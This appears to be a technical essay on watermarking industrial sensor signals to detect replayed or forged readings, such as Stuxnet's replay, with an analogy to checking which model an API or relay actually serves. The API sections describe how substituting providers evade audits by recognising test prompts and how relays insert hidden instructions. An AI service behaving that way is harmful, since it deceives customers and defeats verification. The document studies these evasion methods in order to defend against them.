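# Secret signals that expose an impersonator: watermarked industrial sensors, and whether the same idea can verify which model answers an API

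## Two cases of impersonation: a replayed sensor and a substituted model

A physical watermark is a small, secret random signal that the operator of an industrial plant adds to the plant's control commands. The plant reacts to the signal, so genuine sensor readings carry a faint trace of it that is missing from readings an intruder recorded earlier or made up. In their survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson credit the idea to earlier work by Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, who wanted a defence against recorded readings. Other engineers have since extended it to other kinds of false readings.

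People who buy access to language models over the internet have a similar problem. They pay for a named model but cannot see which model wrote the text they receive. A change to the model's output, determined by a secret key, might expose a substitute the way a watermark exposes a false sensor. A checker needs the key to test for the change. How far the comparison holds depends on details of both cases.

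### Stuxnet and the limits of a secure link

Stuxnet, malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, carried out the best-known replay of sensor readings. The plant ran thousands of gas centrifuges, whose rotors come under stress when gas pressure rises. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a forensic study of the code, describes how the earliest known version exploited that weakness. It infected the Siemens controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges and waited for a rare combination of process conditions. Then it recorded the incoming sensor values for 21 seconds and played them back in a loop for the rest of the attack, while it closed valves to let gas in but not out. The control-room screens showed the loop, and any alarm software would have received it too. The plant's own control program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no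 longer had any effect. The security company Symantec also found that this version took snapshots of normal operation and replayed them to the operators.

Many accounts, including *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), a central paper on the defence, attribute the loop to a later version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the rotors. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware. The later version simply suspended the control program, which left the last speed values frozen in the controller's memory. It is uncertain how much damage the pressure attack did. Langner thinks its makers wanted rotors to wear out early while avoiding a sudden mass failure that would have given them away.

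Encrypting the link between sensor and controller would not have stopped the attack at Natanz, because the malware sat inside the controller and swapped the readings there, beyond the end of any encrypted link. Encryption hides a message from outsiders, and a digital signature shows who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but neither shows that the sender reported what it measured.

An insider is an even harder case. Satchidanandan and Kumar point to Maroochy Shire in Australia, where a disgruntled former employee of a sewage company issued commands that caused a series of faults. (They date the incident to 2003, but Liu and colleagues date it to 2000.) The man had the credentials the system required. They argue that keys and passwords separate honest parties from intruders in a computer network, but not among the devices that touch the plant, where any authorised party may be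 the adversary. They therefore assume a perfect network, in which every recipient knows who sent each message and whether anyone altered it, and ask what a sensor that sends false readings can still do undetected. Their defence relies on physics, because an honest device that secretly disturbs the plant can work out how truthful readings should respond.

### How a defender predicts a reading

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a control loop as using sensors, controllers and actuators to manipulate a physical process. Control engineers call this process the plant. Each enrichment stage at Natanz had a simple control loop. A sensor measured the gas pressure and sent the value to a controller. When the pressure exceeded a set level, the controller signalled an exhaust valve, the actuator, to open until the pressure fell.

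A defender who wants to check a sensor needs an expectation of what it should report. Liu and colleagues use the standard linear model of a plant:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here xₖ is the true state of the plant at step k (such as its pressures and temperatures), uₖ is the command and yₖ is the set of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C come from the defender's knowledge of the plant. The process noise wₖ represents random disturbances in the plant, and the measurement noise vₖ represents random errors in the sensor readings. Because of this noise, even a perfect model of the plant cannot predict a reading exactly.

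The usual predictor is the Kalman filter, which at each step forecasts the state, x̂ₖ, from the readings so far and the last command. When the new reading yₖ arrives, the filter subtracts the expected reading from it to get the residual, rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, to x̂ₖ + Krₖ, where the gain K depends on how reliable the sensors are, given the noise levels. The controller bases its next command on the corrected estimate.

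The defender uses a chi-squared test to decide when residuals are large enough to be suspicious. The test squares the residuals, scales them by their normal spread and adds them up over the last T steps. With m honest sensors, the sum follows a known probability distribution with mean mT. The defender picks a threshold and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds it.

Noise alone sometimes produces a large residual, so some alarms will be false. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that the known distribution gives an exact relation between the threshold and the expected rate of false alarms. With a single sensor and a window of one reading, a threshold of 3.84 flags an honest sensor at 5% of steps, and a threshold of 10.83 at 0.1%. If the sensor reports every second, the higher threshold still produces a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average. The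 probability that a test flags an honest source is its false-alarm rate, and the probability that it flags a dishonest one is its power. Raising the threshold lowers both. A test is useful only if its power exceeds its false-alarm rate, so that it flags dishonest sources more often than honest ones.

A replay attack can reduce the chi-squared test to that level. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) observes that work on residuals concentrated on faults with a specific structure, such as a constant bias or random errors. A replayed recording has no such fault because it consists of genuine readings with genuine noise, and the attacker can produce it without a model of the plant.

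The filter's own equations show why the recording passes. Suppose the controller sets each command to L times the corrected estimate. Substituting that into the forecast gives

x̂ₖ₊₁ = (A + BL)(I − KC)x̂ₖ + (A + BL)Kyₖ

where I is the identity matrix. During a replay, the filter receives the same readings as during the recording, so the last term is the same both times. Only the starting forecast differs, and each step multiplies that difference by (A + BL)(I − KC). If this matrix is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication shrinks any difference to nothing, the forecasts soon match the old ones. The residuals then match the old residuals, which looked normal. Liu and colleagues state the result: the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If the matrix is unstable, the difference grows and detection becomes certain in the long run, so some plants resist replay without any watermark.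 For the others, the defender has to add something to the commands that was not there when the attacker made the recording.

### The model behind an API

Users usually reach a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on somebody else's machines. The request names a model, but *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on checking hosted models, points out that this name is only a claim, not attestation. Attestation is signed evidence from trusted hardware of the software and model that a machine is running.

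An API returns text, sometimes with log-probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, listed eleven API providers in March 2025. Four returned no log-probabilities, and the other seven returned them for at most the top 20 candidates at each position.

Cai and colleagues treat the customer's problem as a test between two hypotheses. If the provider is honest, the answers to every prompt follow the probability distribution of the advertised model. If it is not, the answers to at least some prompts follow a different distribution. Randomness makes the two hard to tell apart, much as noise does in the plant. A model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the advertised model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and one odd answer does not prove that the provider substituted another model.

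Exact equality may also be too strict a standard, because different chips and different ways of grouping requests cause harmless numerical differences. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an honest provider's distribution of answers to stay within an agreed distance of the contracted model's. With no tolerance, a sensitive enough test will flag honest providers, but a generous tolerance can let a slightly degraded copy pass. The paper's definition of honest service also requires honest billing for the words processed, which a test of the model's identity does not cover.

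Four parties can take part in the sale. The developer trained the model, the provider runs it behind an API, an intermediary resells or relays that API, and the customer sends the requests. One company may fill more than one of these roles, which affects what a customer can check.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer serves its own model. If the model is proprietary, nobody else has a copy to compare it with. The developer can also switch models openly. According to 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic routed some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8, notified the user, and identified in the response which model had answered. In model substitution, the seller advertises one model and answers some or all requests with another without disclosing it.

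Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and other companies host the models. *Ventor-QTest* notes that a large model is expensive to run even when its weights are free, so many organisations rent it from a host. The developer has no control over the machine that runs the model. However, the customer has an advantage over the buyer of a proprietary model, because anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights and produce reference answers.

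Some intermediaries between customers and model providers are open about their role. Azure OpenAI is a documented sales channel, and the routing platform OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied less open intermediaries, which they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to proprietary models using their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and do not document the route a request takes. Customers use them because official access is expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable where they live. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them.

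The market as a whole is much larger. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. These relays pool accounts with model providers and issue their own keys. The provider sees only the relay, so neither the provider nor the customer has a clear view of the other. Team Cymru was studying evasion of regional bans and could not read the traffic, so its count does not show how many relays substitute models.

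A relay can also change what passes through it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, assume it may override the customer's settings, insert hidden instructions or rewrite the answer. Any of these changes can make a genuine model look like a different one, and a test based only on answers cannot identify the cause.

The main motive for substitution is cost. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion version. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one about 140. With quantization, a subtler way to save, the provider keeps the advertised model but stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the memory and changes the answers only slightly. A provider may also divert requests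 to another version because the advertised one is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to deceive. An intermediary can charge the advertised model's price, serve something cheaper and keep the difference. Miao and colleagues add that the risk of detection has historically been low.

A seller need not substitute every time. If it sends a share π of requests to the substitute, Miao and colleagues write the distribution that the customer sees as a mixture:

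P(seen) = (1 − π) · P(advertised) + π · P(substitute)

The smaller π is, the closer the mixture comes to the honest distribution and the more answers a test needs. The share can also vary with the prompt, the system's load or the provider's suspicion that a request is part of an audit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), another paper on verifying models, ranks dishonest providers by how much they do to avoid detection. The least careful provider ignores possible tests. A more careful one recognises known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, and the most capable tries to reproduce the genuine model's pattern of answers.

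Any scheme that relies on a secret, for sensors or for models, has to settle five questions:

- Who creates the secret? The party able to alter a model's output may not be the party that fears substitution.
- Who holds the key? A checker needs it, but every additional holder is another place from which it can leak.
- Who runs the check? A customer gains little from a test if the suspect performs it and reports the result.
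- What can the impersonator see? Stuxnet read the sensor values as they reached the controller, and a relay can read the prompts and answers that pass through it.
- Can the impersonator reach the genuine source during the check? Someone with only a recording has to make do with old material, whereas a relay with a working account can request a fresh answer from the real model.

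## Proofs about secret noise in the control input

A replayed recording passes the chi-squared test whenever the matrix Φ = (A + BL)(I − KC) is stable. In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli derived how much a watermark raises the residuals during a replay and how much it degrades control performance. Their attacker only replays recordings. Satchidanandan and Kumar later allowed the sensor to report anything, and proved that it can barely distort its readings without failing one of two simple tests.

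### How a watermark exposes a recording

The controller adds a random signal eₖ to its usual command, which is L times the corrected estimate. It draws a new eₖ at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The zero mean keeps the watermark from pushing the plant steadily in one direction. The designer chooses Σ, whereas the process noise covariance, Q, is a property of the plant.

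The controller knows eₖ, so the Kalman filter can include it in the forecast:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Φx̂ₖ + (A + BL)Kyₖ + Beₖ

In honest operation the watermark shifts the forecast and the real state by the same amount, and the residuals keep their usual size. During a replay, the forecast contains the current watermark, but the readings contain the old one, e′ₖ, from the time of the recording. Let δₖ be the difference between the current forecast and the forecast at the matching moment of the recording. Subtracting one forecast equation from the other gives

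δₖ₊₁ = Φδₖ + B(eₖ − e′ₖ)

Without a watermark the last term is zero and δₖ shrinks to nothing, which is why the replay was invisible. With a watermark, δₖ receives a new random push at every step. Two independent watermarks contribute to it, so its covariance settles at 2U, where U solves

U = ΦUΦᵀ + BΣBᵀ

The residual during a replay is the old, normal-looking residual minus Cδₖ. Let Ω be the normal covariance of the residual. The chi-squared test adds up the quantity rₖᵀΩ⁻¹rₖ, whose expected value is m when all m sensors are honest. During a replay it rises to

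m + 2 tr(CᵀΩ⁻¹CU)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues present this as Mo and Sinopoli's theorem. For a window of T steps, both values are T times as large.

For example, a plant with one state and one sensor might have Φ = 0.5, B = C = 1, a residual variance of 2 and a watermark variance of 0.5. Then U = 0.5/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67, and the expected statistic rises from 1 to about 1.67 per step.

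A single reading gives weak evidence of a replay. A threshold of 10.83 flags an honest sensor at 0.1% of steps and a replay at only about 1.1%. Over 100 steps, the sum averages 100 for an honest sensor and 167 for a replay. A threshold of about 149 on that sum keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1% and flags roughly three out of four replayed windows.

Replays are easier to catch in a system where differences die out slowly. If Φ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same watermark raises the statistic to 3.63, because the effects of many past steps accumulate. As Φ approaches 1, the statistic grows without limit. This fits the earlier result that a replay can be detected without a watermark when Φ is unstable.

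### What the watermark costs

A watermark disturbs the plant it protects. Control engineers often measure performance by the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) cost, the long-run average of xₖᵀWxₖ + uₖᵀVuₖ. The weights W and V express how much the operator minds deviations of the state and large commands. Mo and Sinopoli proved that the watermark raises this cost by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Σ]

The term with V is the cost of moving the actuators, and the term with S is the cost of disturbing the plant, including later effects. S comes from the equation that determines the best controller, and the plant's own process noise adds tr(SQ) to the cost in the same way. The watermark therefore adds to the cost as extra process noise would, plus the cost of moving the actuators.

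Both the cost and the rise in the expected statistic are linear in Σ. Doubling the watermark variance in the scalar example doubles the extra cost and takes the statistic from 1.67 to 2.33. No particular size is best, so the operator has to decide how much performance to give up. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, accordingly describe their countermeasures as optimising the probability of detection by conceding control performance. (SCADA systems are the computer systems that supervise industrial plants.)

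With several actuators, the operator also has to decide how to divide the noise among them. One way is to limit ΔJ and choose the Σ that raises the expected statistic most. Another is to set a minimum rise in the statistic and choose the Σ with the lowest ΔJ. Liu and colleagues note that the two solutions differ only by a scale factor, and that a computer can find them efficiently because both quantities are linear in Σ. There is always an optimal Σ of rank one, which means the controller can draw a single random number at each step and send it to all the actuators in the fixed proportions that raise the expected statistic most per unit of ΔJ.

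*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that under the standard LQG cost, the best feedback gain L does not depend on the watermark's Σ. An engineer can therefore design the controller first and add the watermark afterwards. The paper suggests that this convenience may explain why watermarking research has mostly used that cost.

Other designs reduce the loss of control performance by changing when the watermark is applied. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) mentions one scheme that watermarks only periodically and another that limits the average number of watermarked steps. Liu and colleagues describe watermarks whose values are correlated from one step to the next, which gives the designer more freedom to shape the signal to the plant. A limit on the correlation keeps each value from depending too heavily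 on earlier ones.

### Testing for the secret values themselves

The chi-squared test measures only the size of the residuals, so it does not use everything the defender knows. During a replay, the forecast includes the effect of the current watermark but the readings do not, so that effect appears in the residual with its sign reversed. The defender knows every eₖ and can calculate that effect exactly.

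Liu and colleagues describe a later detector that uses this to compare how probable the residual is under two hypotheses. If the sensor readings are genuine, the residual has mean zero and covariance Ω. Under a replay, it has the calculated mean and covariance Ω + CUCᵀ. The additional covariance comes from the old watermark, whose timing the defender does not know. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test on the ratio of these two probabilities has the highest chance of detecting a replay for a given false-alarm rate.

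The detection rate of this test has no simple formula, so designers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This is the average logarithm of the probability ratio during an attack, and it measures how much evidence each reading supplies. In the scalar example it is about 0.19 per reading, compared with about 0.08 for a test that uses only the size of the residual. Checking for the actual secret values therefore more than doubles the evidence per reading, without disturbing the plant any further.

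### Why a simulated plant passes when there is no secret

Everything so far assumes an attacker who plays back a recording. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider one who controls the sensor and knows both the model of the plant and the control rule. In their simplest case the state is a single number, which an honest sensor would measure exactly:

xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ + wₖ

The process noise wₖ has variance q. Let zₖ be the reading that the sensor reports, and cₖ the command that the control rule calculates from the reports. Without a watermark, the actuator applies uₖ = cₖ. The attacker wrote the reports and knows the rule, and can therefore work out every command. This is enough to run a simulation of the plant, with invented noise w′ₖ of the right variance, and report its output:

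zₖ₊₁ = azₖ + bcₖ + w′ₖ

When the defender subtracts the predictable part, azₖ + bcₖ, the remainder is w′ₖ. This has exactly the same distribution as real process noise, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however long it runs. Meanwhile the controller regulates the simulation, and nothing corrects disturbances in the real plant. If |a| is greater than 1, the real state keeps drifting away while the reports look normal.

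With a watermark, the attacker no longer knows the command. The actuator now applies uₖ = cₖ + eₖ, where eₖ is Gaussian with variance σ². The control rule and the distribution of eₖ can both be public, as long as the values of eₖ stay secret. The real plant responds to these values, and an attacker who doesn't have them cannot simulate that response.

### Two tests of variance

To check the sensor, the defender calculates the part of each reported change that the model and the ordinary command do not explain:

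sₖ = zₖ₊₁ − azₖ − bcₖ

For an honest sensor, sₖ = beₖ + wₖ, the effect of the watermark plus the process noise. This leads to two tests, which Satchidanandan and Kumar number 1 and 2:

- **Noise test (Test 1):** subtract the known watermark effect from sₖ. The long-run average of (sₖ − beₖ)² should equal q.
- **Total test (Test 2):** leave the watermark in. The long-run average of sₖ² should equal q + b²σ².

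Suppose b = 1, the process noise has variance 1, and the watermark has variance 0.25. Suppose also that the controller is memoryless, meaning each command depends only on the latest reading. An honest sensor then scores 1 on the noise test and 1.25 on the total test.

When a sensor replays old readings, the memoryless controller calculates the same ordinary commands as it did during the recording, so sₖ consists of old noise and an old watermark. Its average square is 1.25, the same as for an honest sensor. The noise test subtracts the current watermark, which the recording does not contain, so the subtraction adds variance instead of removing it. The score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

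A sensor that simulates the plant reports noise with no watermark. It scores 1 on the total test and 1.25 on the noise test, failing both. Because the watermark's distribution is public, the attacker could add an invented watermark to the simulation, but would then get the same scores as the replay.

The noise test catches every sensor in this example, but the total test is still needed because an attacker who also observes the real plant can pass the noise test. *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense*, by Satchidanandan and Kumar, gives the counterexample of a sensor that measures the unexplained change in the real state and reports a smaller version of it with the sign reversed. If the attacker chooses the scale correctly, the average square in the noise test is exactly right. With the numbers used here, such a sensor scores 1 on the noise test but only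 0.45 on the total test.

| Behaviour of the sensor | Noise test (honest score 1) | Total test (honest score 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1 | 1.25 |
| Replays a recording | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulates the plant | 1.25 | 1 |
| Reverses and shrinks real changes | 1 | 0.45 |

Each test alone therefore lets some dishonest sensors through. Satchidanandan and Kumar observe that the earlier papers on replay attacks essentially used only the noise test. That test may be enough against a particular kind of attack, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can choose a different one.

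The later paper uses an equivalent form of the total test. If a sensor passes the noise test, it passes the total test exactly when sₖ − beₖ has no correlation with the watermark. In this form the defender checks directly for a trace of the secret values, much as the Neyman–Pearson detector does.

### The zero-power theorem

For a dishonest sensor, sₖ contains something besides the watermark and the process noise. Call this the distortion:

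dₖ = sₖ − beₖ − wₖ

If the sensor is honest, dₖ is zero at every step. Satchidanandan and Kumar call the long-run average of dₖ² the additive distortion power. They prove that a sensor which passes both tests must have a distortion power of zero, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

The proof combines what the two tests require with a limit on what the attacker can know.

1. In the noise test, the defender averages (wₖ + dₖ)². The process noise alone already accounts for the permitted value q. The average of dₖ² plus twice the average of dₖwₖ must therefore be zero. A distortion can pass only if it cancels some of the real noise, so dₖ and wₖ must be negatively correlated.
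2. Passing the total test as well requires the average of dₖeₖ to be zero. The distortion cannot be correlated with the watermark.
3. The attacker sees the real state and can work out the sum beₖ + wₖ, but not its two parts. The best estimate of the noise is a fixed fraction of the sum, β = q/(q + b²σ²), which is 0.8 in the example. The error in this estimate is unpredictable to the attacker, so over time it averages out against any distortion. Hence the average of dₖwₖ equals β times the average of dₖ(beₖ + wₖ).
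4. By step 2, the watermark contributes nothing to that last average. What is left says that the average of dₖwₖ equals β times itself. Since β is less than 1, it must be zero, and by step 1 the average of dₖ² is then zero too.

To hide a distortion, the attacker would have to cancel noise without changing the watermark, but the attacker cannot separate the two. Without a watermark, β would be 1 and step 4 would prove nothing.

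If the plant is stable, with |a| less than 1, the theorem also protects performance. The gap between the reported and the real state, hₖ = zₖ − xₖ, follows

hₖ₊₁ = ahₖ + dₖ

In a stable plant, a distortion of zero power produces a gap of zero power. The variance that the defender calculates from the reports is then the variance of the real state. If the ordinary command is f times the reading, this variance is

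(q + b²σ²) / (1 − (a + bf)²)

With a + bf = 0.5, the variance is 1.33 without the watermark and 1.67 with it, an increase of a quarter. A smaller watermark would add less variance, but the defender would need longer to detect an attack.

False readings can still occur when the distortion has zero average power in the long run, as long as it lasts for a limited time or occurs more and more rarely. In a stable plant the resulting gap fades, but if |a| is greater than 1, a single false step starts a gap that grows by a factor of a at every step, even without further distortion. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove the limit on distortion for unstable plants too, but their performance guarantees cover only stable ones.

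### Larger plants and other kinds of noise

Industrial plants have many sensors, and an attacker who controls several can coordinate their reports. The theorem still holds if the actuators can push the state in every direction, which means the matrix B must have rank n, where n is the number of state variables. If some combination of state variables does not respond to the actuators, its noise contains no watermark, and an attacker who observes that noise can replace it with invented noise of the same variance. When the sensors measure the state only indirectly and with noise of their own, Satchidanandan and Kumar instead require the product CB to have rank equal to the number of sensors. The watermark then reaches every combination of sensor readings within one step.

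This conflicts with the most efficient defence against replay, a rank-one watermark, which moves the plant in only one direction and leaves the noise in all other directions unprotected. Such a watermark can be optimal against an attacker who replays recordings but fail against one who can invent readings.

In many plants a command also affects readings several steps later, so the effects of successive watermarks overlap. The actuator can filter the watermark before applying it, so that its effect reaches the readings as noise that is independent at each step. If the plant's own noise is correlated over time, the watermark has to be correlated in the same way. Both methods work only if the actuator can invert the plant's response with a stable filter.

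The proof also relies on Gaussian noise in step 3, where the best estimate of the noise is a fixed fraction of the sum. This is not generally true for other distributions. Satchidanandan and Kumar avoid the problem by giving the watermark's effect the same distribution as the process noise. The two parts of the sum are then interchangeable, so the best estimate of each is half the total. However, the defender can no longer choose a small watermark. The variance of the noise entering the plant doubles, and in the example the variance of the state would rise to 2.67 instead of 1.67.

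### Honest actuators, secret values and a linear plant

The theorem depends on the actuators applying the commands and the watermark faithfully. Satchidanandan and Kumar defend this assumption in their later paper by treating actuators as simple devices with little or no computing power. A trusted central controller generates the watermark and runs the tests.

When some actuators are dishonest too, an attacker may be able to move the plant as well as misreport its state. *Security of Linear Control Systems* (Satchidanandan, 2019) defines the unsecurable subspace for this case, which is roughly the set of states the plant could reach without the honest devices ever being able to detect it. If the plant starts in this subspace, an attacker can keep it there indefinitely.

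The watermark's values must also remain secret. An attacker who learned eₖ in time could include it in a simulation and pass both tests, for the same reason that a simulation passes without a watermark.

Finally, the theorem requires a linear plant. Satchidanandan and Kumar acknowledge that any system of practical interest is almost certainly nonlinear. They chose linear models because these are easier to analyse and because linear theory has often proved useful for nonlinear systems too. For a nonlinear plant, the theorem holds at best approximately, near one operating point.

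### From infinite time to a finite number of readings

The two tests compare averages over infinite time, but a real defender has to decide after a limited number of readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar explain why the usual statistical methods do not fit. A standard sequential test compares the hypothesis that the sensor is honest with a specific alternative, but nobody knows what distribution an attack will follow. Standard tests also stop once they accept either hypothesis, but the defender can never permanently accept the sensor as honest, because an attacker can behave honestly for a long time before starting. A short attack also may not show up in an average over a long history.

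They therefore propose repeatedly testing a window of recent readings. For an honest sensor, the variances and correlations in the window follow the Wishart distribution, which generalises the chi-squared distribution to several dimensions. The defender uses this distribution to set a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. The window's length limits the delay before detection and, together with the false-alarm rate, determines how strong the watermark has to be.

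In the scalar example, an honest sensor's score on the noise test typically varies by about 0.14 around 1 over 100 readings, so the replay's score of 1.5 stands out clearly. With a tenth of the watermark variance, the replay's expected score would be 1.05, and the defender would need 100 times as many readings to detect the difference equally well. A test for correlation with the secret values would need at most ten times the original number, so the choice of test can matter a great deal when the watermark is weak.

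A test on a fixed-length window has a constant false-alarm rate, so false alarms never stop. This is a problem if each alarm triggers an action. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2019) studies a vehicle with two sets of sensors, one accurate but open to attack and the other less accurate but safe. The vehicle switches to the safe set when a test indicates an attack, so every false alarm makes it steer with worse information.

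Their tests work with a finite number of readings, provided that all the noise stays within known bounds. After N readings, the defender calculates how far the average squared residual is from its expected value, and how strongly the residuals correlate with earlier values of the watermark. Both should be close to zero. The defender compares them with a threshold that shrinks as readings accumulate:

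t_N = √((1 + ρ) S log N / N)

Here S is a constant that depends on the plant and the bounds on the noise (not the cost matrix of the same name), and ρ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The probability that an honest sensor exceeds the threshold falls at least as fast as 1/N^(1+ρ). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many false alarms occur.

Hespanhol and colleagues also prove that their tests miss a replay at only finitely many steps. The same result holds for a wider family of attacks, in which the attacker scales the true readings and adds the output of a simulated plant. Unlike the zero-power theorem, it does not cover every possible strategy. A perturbation whose total effect stays below a fixed limit can escape detection at all but finitely many steps.

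The guarantee against endless false alarms has two weaknesses. The test averages all readings since the first, so an attack that begins late can take a long time to detect. The bounds are also very conservative. When Hespanhol and colleagues simulated a car keeping to its lane, they set ρ to −0.98 to get fast enough detection, although the proof requires a positive value. Their thresholds were less than a seventh of the smallest that the proof covers, so the theorem supports the form of their test but not the thresholds they used.

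### When the defender's model is wrong

All these tests compare readings with numbers the defender is supposed to know, and an error in those numbers can make an honest sensor look dishonest. In the scalar example, if the process noise has variance 1.5 but the defender believes it is 1, an honest sensor scores 1.5 on the noise test, the same as a replay. Hespanhol and colleagues also warn that a persistent disturbance missing from the model can make watermarking less accurate.

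One remedy is to learn a model of the plant while it runs. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates the plant's response from the correlation between the readings and past watermark values, then updates the watermark and the detector. Both converge with probability one to the best designs for the true plant. The method requires that the plant be stable without control and that no attack occur during the learning phase. An attacker already present at the start could cause the algorithm to learn a false model.

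*Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (Olfat, Sloan and colleagues, 2020) deals with a narrower kind of uncertainty, in which the defender knows the plant's dynamics but knows only a set of values that contains the covariance of the measurement noise. This could describe a fleet of nearly identical machines, or a vehicle whose laser sensors become less accurate in bad weather. The ordinary test measures how well the data fit one assumed covariance. The paper's test finds the best fit among all the permitted covariances and raises an alarm only if even that fit is poor.

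With a large enough window, the false-alarm rate of the ideal version does not depend on which permitted covariance is the true one. Olfat and colleagues describe this as a form of fairness, because an ordinary test could give people in some climates more false alarms than people in others. The ideal version is hard to compute, so they use an approximation. They also extend the method to slowly changing noise by enlarging the permitted set according to how much the covariance can change in one step.

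In one of their simulations, the defender assumed the same noise variance for three measurements, but one had 30 times that variance and the other two had less than a fifth of it. The ordinary test could not clearly distinguish the attacked system from the healthy one, while the robust test could. But the robust test also accepts independent noise added by an attacker if the total stays within the permitted set, because the readings then look the same as those of an uncompromised sensor in worse conditions. The wider the set of conditions the defender has to allow for, the more noise an attacker can add this way.

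## Keyed filters on the sensor's own output

Secret noise in the control input disturbs the plant even when nobody is attacking it. A sensor-output watermark avoids this by altering each reading after the sensor has taken it and restoring it before the controller uses it. Ferrari and Teixeira (2021) describe the method in detail in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*. They assume an attacker who can see and change the readings sent over the network from the sensor to the controller, and who knows the model of the plant but not the key.

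### Filtering and restoring a reading

A filter calculates each output from the current reading and earlier values. A very simple one adds a secret fraction θ of the previous reading, so that the sensor transmits

ỹₖ = yₖ + θyₖ₋₁

The receiver also knows θ and applies the inverse filter:

ŷₖ = ỹₖ − θŷₖ₋₁

Suppose θ is 0.2 and the sensor reads 1.0 and then 1.1. For the second reading it sends 1.3, and the receiver subtracts 0.2 to recover 1.1. Ferrari and Teixeira's simulated filters multiply the current reading by a number close to 1, then add or subtract up to 7.5% of each of the previous three readings.

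The restored reading equals the original exactly if both ends use the same parameters and their filters store the same past values. The controller then issues the same commands as it would without a watermark, so control performance does not change. An engineer can add the filters without redesigning the controller or the detector. Both the filter and its inverse must be stable, so that a small difference between their stored values fades. In the simple example, this means θ must lie between −1 and 1.

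Now suppose that an attacker replays readings y′ₖ that the sensor filtered with an older value, θ′. The receiver removes the current filter instead of the old one, which leaves an error εₖ in the restored reading:

εₖ = (θ′ − θ)y′ₖ₋₁ − θεₖ₋₁

If θ′ equals θ, the error decays to zero and the replay passes. If θ′ was 0.2, θ is now −0.1 and the recorded reading is steady at 1, the error settles at 0.33. A source that has no key and sends plausible readings unfiltered corresponds to θ′ = 0, and with the same θ and reading its error settles at 0.11. In both cases the error shows up in the residual.

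Using different filters does not guarantee detection, because the error is proportional to the recorded signal and a recording that stays at zero produces no error. Ferrari and Teixeira (2017) also note in *Detection and Isolation of Replay Attacks through Sensor Watermarking* that detection with an outdated filter depends on what the attacker recorded.

### Finding the sensor that an attacker has impersonated

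Each sensor has its own filter, which needs only that sensor's readings. Some earlier coding schemes combined the outputs of several sensors, so they required extra communication and could not work in a plant with only one sensor.

Giving each sensor a different filter also helps locate an attack. *Detection and Isolation of Routing Attacks through Sensor Watermarking* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2017) studies an attacker who changes the sender's label on a message, so that a reading from sensor 1 appears to come from sensor 2. If the two sensors give equal readings, no detector can notice the swap without a watermark. With different filters, the relabelled message still carries sensor 1's watermark, which doesn't match its label.

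The detector marks a sensor as compromised when its residual exceeds that sensor's threshold. It then estimates the state of the plant from the remaining sensors, which must provide enough information to do so. It uses that estimate to calculate what each sensor would have sent through its own filter, and finds which of these signals best matches the suspicious one. In a simulation with three sensors, this method correctly traced the false signal on channel 2 to sensor 1.

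Somebody could also swap the sensors' cables, so that sensor 2 applies its own valid filter to the wrong signal. Without filters, the receiver cannot distinguish this from a change of labels. Filters make the two distinguishable, but a cable swap that was undetectable without filters remains undetectable with them, because a filter identifies the device that sent a reading and cannot show that the device measured the right thing.

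### False signals that imitate the plant

Some attackers add a false signal to the genuine readings instead of replacing them. The hardest such signal to detect follows one of the plant's natural patterns of motion, growing or shrinking by a factor λ at each step as the plant would. The readings still fit the model, as if the plant had started from a slightly different state. If λ is greater than 1, the controller responds to this false motion and drives the real plant further and further from its intended state.

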